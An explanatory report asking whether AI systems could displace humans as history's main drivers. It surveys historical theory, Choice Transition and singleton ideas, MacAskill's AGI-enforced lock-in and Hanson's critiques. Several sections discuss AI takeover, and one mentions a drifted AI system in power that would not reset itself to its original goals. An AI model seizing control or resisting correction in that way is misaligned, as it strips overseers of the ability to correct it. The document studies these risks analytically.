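# Could non-human agents replace humans as the main drivers of history?

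## What it means to drive history

Non-human agents, such as AI systems, would replace humans as the main drivers of history if the course of events over centuries depended mostly on them rather than on human individuals, institutions and states. Long before computers existed, philosophers and historians argued about whether history was driven by God, exceptional people, ordinary people in large numbers, or impersonal conditions such as geography and economics. AI fits these categories badly because people build it, but it can then pursue goals without further instruction.

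Some governments now treat the matter as urgent. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that advises him on such risks, thinks, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Donald Trump has taken the opposite position, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The two men disagree about policy, but both assume that humans are in control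 now and could remain so. Many historians and social theorists would dispute that humans are in control now, so it helps to settle what driving history would involve and whether anyone has been doing it.

### Agents and tools

An agent here means a system that takes in information and acts in ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. It need not be conscious. People and rats are agents by this definition, but landslides are not. A thermostat barely qualifies, which is one reason researchers have tried to measure agency by degrees. States and companies gather information and pursue aims for longer than any human lifetime, but they do so largely through people. Some writers regard them as agents in their own right, while others regard them as shorthand for the people inside. Since this dispute affects the answer to the report's question, it is safer to name states and companies separately.

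For AI, the most important distinction is between an agent and a tool. In *What LLMs mean for "Agency"*, the historian Henry Snow bases this distinction on autonomous judgment. People give a tool commands, but they give an agent an objective and let it work out how to achieve it. Snow's example is a ship repair yard in eighteenth-century Antigua, where slaveholders needed enslaved workers who could judge for themselves how to caulk a hull or repair a sail. Those workers used the same latitude to help people flee the plantations and join the Royal Navy, a problem the island's government admitted it never solved. Snow concludes that a perfectly controllable agent is impossible, because the judgment that makes an agent useful also limits how far anyone can control it.

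That seems right about prediction but too hasty about control. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program cannot foresee its moves but can be quite sure it will play to win. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how far people can rely on an agent's goals when they cannot foresee its actions, which is an empirical question.

### Three senses of driving

"Driving history" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

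In the causal sense, a driver is whatever makes the largest difference to what happens. But almost everything makes some difference. William James remarked in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880) that some of the remote conditions of a sparrow's fall lie in the Milky Way. The causal sense is usable only if we compare what happened with what would have happened if a given agent had been absent or had acted otherwise. The size of that difference is the agent's counterfactual influence.

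In the explanatory sense, a driver is whatever figures most in the best account of events. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, use this test to compare forces at very different levels. Physics governed every atom in the dinosaurs, but evolution is much more useful for understanding them. The answer depends partly on what one wants to explain, so two historians can name different drivers without either being wrong.

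The deliberate sense is the most demanding. A driver in this sense steers history, meaning that it influences large-scale outcomes on purpose and foresees the result. A ruler who blunders into a world war drives history causally but does not steer it.

The Black Death shows that something can drive history in one of these senses but not in another. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and hardly any king of the period had as large an effect. But the bacterium had no foresight, so it did not steer events. It is also not always the best explanation of what followed. Plague struck both western and eastern Europe, but serfdom faded in much of the west and hardened in much of the east. Historians explain that difference by pointing to landlords, towns and states.

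Napoleon meant to reshape Europe. But in an 1894 letter, *Engels to Borgius*, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued that France's exhausted republic had made a military dictator necessary, and that without Napoleon another man would have filled the role. If Engels was right, Napoleon steered a great deal in the short run but had little counterfactual influence in the long run, and the condition of the republic best explains his rule.

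The American constitution is a better example of steering that lasted. John Adams wrote in 1787 that the institutions America was making would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that a wrong start would be very hard to undo. The AI governance researcher Guive Assadi cites this remark in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to support the view that contingent decisions can shape later history, since some enduring constitutions do not look like what competition would have favoured anyway. The constitution's drafters steered with some foresight, and generations of judges, officials and voters have carried the effect forward; the document itself is not an agent. The drafters' foresight was limited, though, and they made no provision in the text for the political parties that soon dominated the system.

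### Great men, societies and substitutes

Thomas Carlyle made the classic case for individuals in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841). He held that the history of what people have accomplished is at bottom the history of great men, and that everything accomplished in the world results from their thoughts. On this view, great men drive history in all three senses, because they intend the events and their thoughts cause and explain them.

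Herbert Spencer, in *The Study of Sociology* (1873), asked where the great man comes from. If God sent him, the great-man theory of history is theology. If he has natural origins, he is a product of the society that existed before him: "Before he can remake his society, his society must make him." Spencer supported this with claims about race and heredity that nobody should accept now, but he also had an argument that doesn't depend on them. Even if genius could appear anywhere, James Watt could not have built a steam engine among people who had no iron, and Moltke, the Prussian strategist, could not have won great campaigns without a nation of some forty million to supply his soldiers. Spencer compared crediting the leader alone to marvelling at the grain of detonating powder that fires a cannon while ignoring the charge, the shell and the gun. He allowed that a capable leader is almost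 all-important in early societies, whose histories consist of little but war, but he thought that in larger and more complex societies, new institutions and habits appear without any king or legislator having thought of them.

Spencer's cannon analogy shows that a leader is not enough by himself, which is less than Spencer wanted to establish. Someone interested in counterfactual influence also needs to know whether the cannon would have fired without that leader, and at what target, and the analogy leaves both questions open.

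The Marxist tradition tried to close that gap. Marx had written in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that people make their own history, but under circumstances they inherit and do not choose. Engels added that leaders are replaceable. He argued first that the necessary man has always appeared, citing Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. This is weak evidence because it includes only the occasions when someone did appear. Half a century earlier, Carlyle had said that some ages went to ruin because the great man they called for did not come. Engels also cited parallel discovery. Several French and English historians were working towards Marx's materialist theory of history before 1850, and the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan reached it separately. This evidence is better because it identifies actual substitutes. But it may not apply to rulers, since many scholars can work on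 one problem at the same time, while a country usually has one head of government.

Engels also confined the claim to long periods and wide fields. He expected politics and ideas to zigzag in the short run, but to follow economic development more closely the longer the period. On this view, France under a different dictator could have fought quite different wars and still been much the same a century later. Economists have since statistically tested the influence of individual leaders, but a claim about centuries is much harder to check.

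James, defending Carlyle against Spencer, proposed a mechanism that partly supports both sides. He compared great men to the spontaneous variations in Darwin's theory. Society does not produce a genius's peculiar qualities, any more than an animal's surroundings produce the variation it is born with, but it does preserve or destroy him. If he is preserved, he changes society in turn, much as a newly arrived species upsets the balance of plants and animals in a region.

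Twentieth-century sociologists restated the debate as one between structure, the lasting arrangements that limit or widen people's choices, and agency, the capacity to act independently and choose freely. (The definition of an agent given above doesn't require free choice.) Many later theorists, including Anthony Giddens, gave weight to both, arguing that people act within structures and reproduce or alter them by acting.

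Historians have found agency hard to define. Snow describes how scholars of slavery adopted the term to show that enslaved people shaped events, but then found that if agency means only that people remained human and did things, the claim that they had it is always true and too broad to be useful. Similarly, showing that an AI system is an agent does not establish how much it matters to history.

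Snow also regards political and economic structures as agency accumulated over millennia, and thinks that language models blur the distinction between agency and structure. They can behave like agents, yet they consist almost entirely of patterns in what people have already written. If that is right, a world shaped by such models would be familiar in one respect, because past generations would still weigh on the living, as Marx complained they did. This description becomes less accurate as developers train models more by trial and error on tasks and less on human text.

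### Four possible futures

AI might remain a tool of human drivers. A Hoover Institution commentary argues that AI's fate and meaning will come from the uses humans design, and that "We are still driving the story." Even a system that outperformed every living expert could remain a tool in this sense, as long as people set its objectives and could withdraw them. But "still driving" describes the present, and the claim about the future needs a reason to expect that people would keep that ability.

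Alternatively, AI systems could become one driver among several, with large influence over areas such as research or finance, while people kept control of armies and courts. The drivers would then be hard to count. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D point out that a company or government that combined AI planning with human judgment might be best regarded as a new kind of steering entity, rather than as a group of people with good software or an AI system with human staff.

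AI could also become the main driver without seizing power. Assadi imagines AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or effectively than humans, and people handing it most useful work, the most important decisions and the enforcement of laws. If some group of humans had once chosen the AI's goals, and those goals never drifted, Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future. AI systems would make nearly all the difference from day to day, but the drivers in the deliberate sense would be the people who set the goals, perhaps long dead, in roughly the same position as Adams and his contemporaries.

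The remaining possibility is a future that no agent steers. Assadi calls one version of it an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical model is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased. No one chose this for humanity, and no one could have with Stone Age technology. In Assadi's hypothetical future, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves compete for work, and the competition gradually changes what they want. AI systems could easily be the main driver of such a world in the causal sense, even though none of its many capable agents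 steered it.

Assadi concedes that modern societies have some room for choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably costs them economically. Engels would have said that people had never steered history as a whole. He wrote that they make their history, but "not as yet with a collective will". If he was right, a future that no agent steers would resemble the past in that respect.

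### What would count as displacement

Displacement occurs when humans, alone or through their institutions, stop being the main driver of history. Different senses of "driver" call for different evidence of displacement.

In the causal sense, humans would no longer be the main drivers of history if changing the goals of AI systems would alter the coming centuries more than changing people's goals would. This is a better test than asking how much would change if the systems were removed. Switching off the world's electricity grids would disrupt more lives than removing any president, yet nobody thinks the grids have replaced humans as the main drivers of history.

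After explanatory displacement, a competent historian would have to write mainly about AI systems and their dealings with one another, with human politics as background. The displacement could happen gradually, and historians might well disagree by decades about when it occurred.

In the deliberate sense, the clearest case of replacement is one where AI systems' plans shape large-scale outcomes and people's plans no longer do. If Engels was right that people never steered history in this sense, an AI system that did so would not be replacing them. If people do have partial control over events today and competition weakens it, they have still been displaced, even if no AI system takes control.

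Humans could stop being the main drivers of history without going extinct. People governed from a distant capital can live long and comfortable lives without any say in their laws, and humans could be in that position with respect to AI. Extinction can also happen without another agent taking over, as it would if an asteroid killed everyone. Assadi likewise distinguishes the evolutionary future from both extinction and takeover by AI systems.

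Unemployment is also distinct from displacement. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a forum at Georgetown University that people who lose their jobs to AI will have no others to go to, because sufficiently capable AI could do those too, according to NextShark's *'Godfather of AI' warns of AI's dangers*. Senator Bernie Sanders said at the same event that the fundamental issue was who controls AI and who benefits from it. People have often had power without working, or worked without having power. Landed aristocrats governed countries while doing little paid work, and the enslaved shipwrights of Antigua had no say in government. A population living on dividends could keep control of the machines that did all its work, and a fully employed one could spend its days carrying out instructions from AI systems. Mass unemployment might still lead to displacement, since people whose labour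 nobody needs cannot threaten to withhold it.

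## From blind forces to deliberate steering

Humans can lose control of history only if they have some. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think humans have a little control, that they gained it recently, and that someone or something will probably end up with much more.

Their account starts ten billion years ago, when the best explanation of what was happening in the universe would have been physics, as galaxies formed and supernovas made heavy metals. Ten million years ago it would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, as farming took hold, it would have been culture. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Even within culture, people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria. Culture overtook biological evolution largely because it works faster. A village can take up a new crop in a few years, while a useful gene needs many generations to spread.

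Modern humans can look ahead, but Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think humans do this well only at small and medium scales, such as when constructing a building or running a vaccination campaign. People in the 1870s presumably did not want their great-great-grandchildren to face nuclear weapons and climate change. People have also made larger efforts, such as the abolition of slavery, communism and the United Nations, and some of these efforts had real success. But the number and competence of their supporters do not explain very well which ones succeeded, and all had important consequences that nobody expected. Much of the rest of history comes from laws and companies that people created but cannot easily change, from markets and arms races whose results nobody chose, and from natural limits. Factory farming, for example, grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat, even though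 many of the buyers find such farming repugnant.

The line between medium and large scales is blurry, though. The eradication of smallpox required Cold War rivals to cooperate, and its effects could last as long as civilisation does. People seem able to steer events at a very large scale when the goal is narrow and nearly everyone shares it. They are much worse at choosing what international politics will look like in fifty years.

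### What explanatory share measures

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D decide which force dominates a period by asking what proportion of a good explanation would be about each force, and they sketch these proportions as curves over time. The curves may show only what interests the person explaining.

That suspicion is partly right. Nearly all the matter in the universe still behaves as one would expect from physics alone, so an astronomer could put physics first even now. The essay ranks culture first because it seeks explanations in the style of big history, which looks for the patterns that drive the growth of complexity. Even people who share that interest can divide the past differently. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* places AI in a single history of life, using a scheme from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In their major transitions, separate living things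 typically combine into larger ones, as cells did when they formed animals. This scheme doesn't need a moment when culture took over from evolution. It also makes dates harder to fix. Antikythera suggests that one could make a principled case for dating artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the 1940s, when the first cybernetic models learned to predict sequences.

Once the question is fixed, however, explanatory share depends on facts about the world. Any competent explanation of why crops and pasture cover more than a third of the world's land must include people, whatever the historian's tastes.

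The curves are best read as a rough ranking rather than a precise measurement. A wheat field needs rain, genes and farmers, and asking what percentage of the harvest is due to each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

The share of history that deliberate steering explains can also fall without any loss of control. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D allow that new forces could appear in a well-steered world, provided that whoever was steering understood and accepted them first. They imagine a new theory of population ethics, the study of how many people there should be, becoming one of the forces that shape history. Historians would then write a great deal about the theory and less about the steering, even though the steering was as effective as ever. Similarly, in the future where AI systems do nearly everything in pursuit of goals that people once chose, humans would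 no longer be part of the explanation but would still be in control.

### The Choice Transition

The essay defines a Choice Transition as a shift to a world where deliberate steering determines which major forces emerge and how much influence they have. Whoever was steering would have to stop outside forces from displacing them and understand the forces arising from their own activity. They would not need to be all-powerful. In principle, a sufficiently robust ideology could have achieved this in a pre-industrial society that was still vulnerable to nature in many ways. There would not have to be a single chooser either, since a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could qualify.

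Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect the transition if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition meets three conditions. It must have enough foresight to understand and shape new forces, it must care significantly about long-term consequences, and its members must be able to coordinate. The world currently falls far short on all three. But they think some agent will very likely meet all three conditions eventually, partly because technology can improve foresight and coordination, and partly because those who care about the distant future are the most likely to invest in shaping what later agents want.

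If I had to choose, I would put more weight on the forecast than on the conditions, because it is almost true by definition that an agent with enough power, foresight, concern and coordination can steer history.

The forecast depends on foresight growing faster than the world's complexity, and AI could increase both. A government with AI planners can see further ahead, but its rivals will have AI planners too, which will make their plans harder to predict.

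C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which a reader of the essay pointed to, contains an earlier and gloomier version of the idea. In it, a ruling caste of "Conditioners" learns to make later generations into whatever it likes. Lewis thought those generations would be weaker than their ancestors, even with wonderful machines, because their ancestors would have already decided how the machines were to be used. A co-author replied that Lewis had influenced the essay, but that the Choice Transition does not require a ruling minority or perfect control over descendants. Still, Lewis's worry applies to any very successful steering, since one generation's control can reduce the next generation's.

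AI could affect the transition in six ways, according to Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D. It could give people more foresight. It could help them coordinate, for instance by negotiating on their behalf through temporary AI agents that see both sides' secrets and are then deleted. AI systems could do some of the steering themselves. Automation could centralise power, because elites who no longer need workers have less reason to share power with them, and a ruler with capable AI can manage a large domain without relying on deputies. Competition between highly optimised AI systems could displace deliberate steering. Finally, automated research could speed events up so much that some actors complete the transition while others are still bewildered.

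The essay's candidates for who ends up steering history include a democratic world republic, a single dominant state, an immortal dictator, one AI system, a coalition of many AI systems, and a broad coalition of humans with superintelligent assistants. The last candidate, an overarching ideology, differs from the others because it cannot think or act. But far-sighted followers could make sure that only people or machines loyal to it ever held power. Its followers would then steer history, though none of them would be free to change course.

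### A single decision-maker

Many of these candidates would be singletons, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as world orders with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

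Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count those cultures and their shared values as a singleton, even without a government. A superintelligent machine could also be one if it enforced only a few background rules and the inhabitants hardly noticed it. Most accounts of daily events would barely mention such a machine, so it would be another case of an agent having control without explaining much of what happens.

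Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international bodies. The recent part of that trend is less clear. The United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography could make it harder.

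All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But a bad singleton has no rivals to correct it. When one state among many stagnates, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and ideas can come in from abroad. A singleton also won't necessarily complete a Choice Transition, since it may not care about the distant future and may gradually let its control weaken.

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a defensive advantage so large that local authorities can ignore their rivals. If an unchosen future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. For example, if each has a one-in-two chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the chance of an unchosen future is at least one in eight.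 Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but he argues that dismissing an unchosen future takes a lot of confidence in at least one of the three.

### Effects that last

To drive history over the long run, an agent must have lasting effects. A world government that collapsed after fifty years would only be an episode, and most effects seem to fade. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the effects of some events this century probably won't. He looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise, whose effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. Only the first two requirements matter for causal influence, but steering also requires predictability, because an agent has to foresee a result to aim for it.

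MacAskill prefers this concept to "lock-in", which suggests a state that society cannot leave. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change their minds but never do. He also wants the concept to cover events that narrow the range of possible futures without making any one state of society permanent. For example, whether the United States or China became dominant after the creation of superintelligence might matter for a very long time, even if the winner's system of government kept changing.

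History has been in constant flux so far, but MacAskill does not think this shows that the flux will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He gives two groups of reasons why history might settle too.

One group would give agents more control over what comes after them. MacAskill's most detailed example is a constitution that AGI enforces. A dominant power first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI authority over the police and military, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution,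 instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Death has also limited rulers' control, but digital minds need not age. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who did die could design their successors' values, and a population designed to approve of its government would need no surveillance. People might also fix their own beliefs permanently. For example, a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt.

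The other group of reasons is that the disruptions that have upset past plans could end. New inventions would stop overturning societies once people had discovered nearly everything. A single dominant power would face no outside rivals. Even without such a power, a lasting advantage for defenders could freeze the balance of power. This might happen in space if whoever reached a star system first could hold it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

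A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to become secure for another twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Because the terms double, seventeen of them cover more than a million years. If each term had a 90 per cent chance of going to plan, the chance that all seventeen did would be about 17 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would be about 84 per cent. Escape velocity therefore requires each term to be extremely secure, or the risk of failure to keep shrinking.

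MacAskill expects that knowing everything that happens by 2100 would remove about a third of the variance in how well the future might turn out. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, but a fairly moderate one, since it leaves two-thirds of the variance to later centuries.

He also notes that humans could have non-human successors without AI. He thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually.

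### Hanson's objection

MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, compared present-day society to molten glass that could take many shapes before it sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called it contentious both that society is especially malleable now and that history tends to be malleable early and rigid later.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts more generally that individuals today can do much to shape the distant future. *Future Influence Is Hard* imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within the next few millennia. This person could have done little to change the course of civilisation. They might have slightly helped their family or perhaps their nation, mostly over the next few decades. Hanson thinks the same was true at almost every time and place, so he wants concrete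 arguments from anyone who claims that the present is very different. He suspects that people overestimate their influence because talking about the future is a way to display their values.

In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, Hanson compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night, who should look for the nearest rocks rather than daydream about a better river. People coordinate worse over larger distances and longer times, and organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He even claims that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

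The thousand-year example is good evidence against steering but weaker evidence against causal influence. The founder of a religion might greatly change the next thousand years without foreseeing how. The claim about our ancestors is also hard to check, because nobody can observe a world in which they didn't try.

Perhaps few of our ancestors tried to steer civilisation. Moynihan (2026) recounts in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* that people had to discover that the future is undecided at scales beyond a single life. If most of our ancestors lacked that idea, their failure to steer civilisation is weak evidence about what deliberate attempts could achieve. Hanson partly anticipates this reply, since he gives his imagined medieval person unusual foresight and still finds nothing useful for them to do.

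Hanson has since come to want more steering, though he has not concluded that it would be easy. He told The Generalist's *Modern meditations* that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures once competed, and war, famine and poverty weeded out habits that worked badly. He said the world now has something close to a single culture, which celebrates change and is rich enough to face little selection. He thinks it drifts at random or for the worse, and cites low fertility as an example. In *The End of Culture* (2026), he proposes replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. One reader replied that a company can define its members and objectives, but a modern society cannot easily decide who steers.

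Hanson's favourite mechanism, described in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, is to let betting markets guide policy towards measurable outcomes. Perhaps 30 per cent of the weight would go to a goal that people held sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space. If a large polity adopted this mechanism and stuck to it, that would be a Choice Transition of sorts. Hanson wrote in October 2026 that without new ways to adapt, civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely.

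### Does AI make influence last?

MacAskill's 2025 essay makes the kind of concrete argument Hanson asked for. It describes mechanisms that no medieval ruler had, such as copying a loyal official exactly or checking a successor's mind against the original. Assadi adds that AGI could use digital error correction to preserve complicated values that writing would lose, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted.

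Hanson had answered an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argued that immortality does not lead to takeover, because a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, and that it does not guarantee stable values either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, yet it "consistently rots". He thought MacAskill's case depended on a single AI system rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He also warned that any central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one.

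Exact copying can preserve the wording of an AGI's goals, but it doesn't settle how to apply them in a changed world. A program from 1990 may be intact and still fail to run because the machines around it have changed. An AGI could adapt itself to new machines, but its goals could drift as it did so, and the original copy may be a poor judge of whether they had. That copy would have to assess systems and situations far beyond anything it knew, much as Madison would if he were revived to rule on data privacy. Restoring that copy also requires someone with both the power and the wish to do it, and a system that had drifted while in charge might have neither reason nor obligation to reset itself.

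The 2025 essay's account of takeover relies less on one runaway system. MacAskill argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating, even a small lead could give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. He also describes ways for several powers to entrench themselves side by side. They could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, but each side would need to verify what the other's systems valued, which depends on advances in interpreting neural networks. Or they could rely on strong defences, although every past period of defensive advantage, from castles to trenches, eventually ended.

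So AI is a good reason to think the present could be exceptional, but only if developers can give AI systems reliable goals and those systems keep their power. It is a much weaker reason to think that an ordinary individual has unusual influence. The people who set the goals of the most powerful systems might shape the next million years, while everyone else had about as little influence as Hanson's medieval forecaster. These systems would also preserve a badly specified goal, and then the lasting influence would belong to the AI rather than to anyone who had meant to steer history.

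## Successful agents as solutions to problems set by their environment

An older line of thought suggests that even if AI systems could preserve their goals for a million years, the choice of those goals would matter less than it seems to, because the agents that last are the ones that suit their surroundings. On this account, a successful agent is a solution to a problem set by its environment. Someone who understood the problem well enough could work out much of the agent's design without seeing the agent. If that agent had never existed, the environment would sooner or later have favoured another much like it, which is roughly what Engels believed about Napoleon.

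The idea is most familiar from biology. In *Adaptation* (1978), the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the view, which he went on to attack, that organisms face problems set by the outside world and natural selection produces better and better solutions. In the industrial districts of nineteenth-century England, for example, air pollution killed the lichens on tree trunks, so birds could easily see the pale form of the peppered moth against the dark bark, and a black form largely replaced it. In rural Wales, where lichens still covered the oaks, the pale form remained the more common one. The state of the bark predicts the colour of the moths, and no individual moth affected the outcome.

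Biologists also reason backwards from the solution to the problem. *Stegosaurus* had large bony plates along its back, which might have deterred predators, attracted mates or shed heat. An engineering analysis supported the last explanation, because the plates were porous, which suggests a rich blood supply, and the largest stood over the bulkiest part of the body. But this method can mislead, because a part may not be a solution to anything. Biologists failed to find a convincing use for the human chin, then realised that it is a by-product of two regions of the jaw growing differently.

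### Firms that happen to fit

The economist Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximise their profits. Alchian replied that under uncertainty any decision could have a range of results, so managers have no rule for picking the one that will turn out to be most profitable. Markets can still select good decisions, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. The surviving firms may therefore seem to have adapted to their environment when it actually selected them.

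Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded travellers set off again and the pattern of traffic changes, though nobody has changed route. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

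Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The number of remaining pairs is inversely proportional to the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long, about a tenth as many remain. A dynasty or company that has lasted for centuries may have been well run, but nobody can rule out luck without knowing how many others started.

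According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists value Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists regard it as a powerful defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. But the argument doesn't establish that firms maximise profits, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. If they are all lazy, a slightly less lazy firm will flourish. An observer who knows what a market rewards can tell which of the existing firms will grow, but can't assume that the best possible firm will ever appear.

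### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, used the same idea to explain behaviour from one moment to the next. *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, begins with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is but can't foresee the obstacles, so it climbs a small dune at an angle and goes around a pebble. Its path looks complicated, but the complexity comes from the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well take a very similar path. Simon thought engineers could build an ant-sized machine that would do the same by following a few simple rules.

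He then proposed that humans are also quite simple, and that their behaviour looks complex mostly because their environment is. He limited the claim to thinking, leaving out glands and viscera, and he counted most of what a person remembers as part of the environment.

Counting memory as part of the environment makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. A surgeon's training and a nation's memory of a war both become part of the environment. Much of what distinguishes one decision-maker from another is then environmental by definition, and earlier people created most of that environment.

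The ant's destination also matters. An ant with a home at the other end of the beach would meet the same kinds of obstacle but leave a very different track. If Simon is right, an AI system that took over a government department and kept the department's aims might do much the same things as the officials it replaced, since it would face the same laws, budgets and rivals. If it had other aims, those obstacles would affect how it pursued them but would not determine the outcome.

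### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made part of this picture mathematical in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby began by defining survival. A mouse can be in many states, only some of which we regard as a living mouse, and it survives an encounter with a cat if it ends up in one of those. More generally, an organism lives as long as certain essential variables, such as its temperature, stay within limits. A regulator is anything that keeps these variables within their limits despite outside disturbances. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust.

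Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different responses an active regulator needs. Suppose a gust can push a ship off course by any whole number of degrees from one to eight, with equal probability. The helmsman can either do nothing or steer back by four degrees. The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. That is true here, since the ship's final error depends on the size of the gust if the helmsman always responds in the same way.

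The helmsman's best policy is to ignore gusts of one to four degrees and steer back after larger ones, which always leaves an error of one, two, three or four degrees. No policy can leave fewer than four possible errors, because each response turns different gusts into different errors, so with two responses at most two of the eight gusts can end in the same error. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. The gusts have three bits of variety and the helmsman's responses have one, so at least two bits remain. The helmsman would need eight responses to hold the ship on a single heading.

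The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces different outcomes. It doesn't apply to one of Ashby's exercises, in which a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Two of them drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so the butler can satisfy any of the three with only two drinks. Shells also break the assumption, since they prevent injury from many different blows. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of Ashby's principle, handles this by subtracting an extra term for passive buffering.

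Ashby's law applies to government ministries and machines as well as to individual people. If a government used ten standard procedures to deal with a million distinct problems, there would still be at least 100,000 distinct results, under Ashby's assumption. An environment that produces more kinds of disturbance therefore favours agents with more kinds of response. This could give AI systems an advantage, although a government could also use AI to widen its own range of responses, or ban some of the activities that cause the disturbances.

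### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator also has to match its responses to the right disturbances. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant argued that this requires a model. They claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. The paper's abstract says that a living brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. If so, one could learn an environment's structure by examining the internal workings of any agent that handled it well.

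The proof shows much less than this. John Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then responds to it. The regulator need not work out the state itself, and may even respond in the same way to every state. For example, a lamp that is always on keeps a stairwell lit without containing any information about when the sun sets.

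*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. In its setup, an agent and an environment affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps. An observer picks a set of acceptable situations, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a group of acceptable situations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that can occur with that state within the group.

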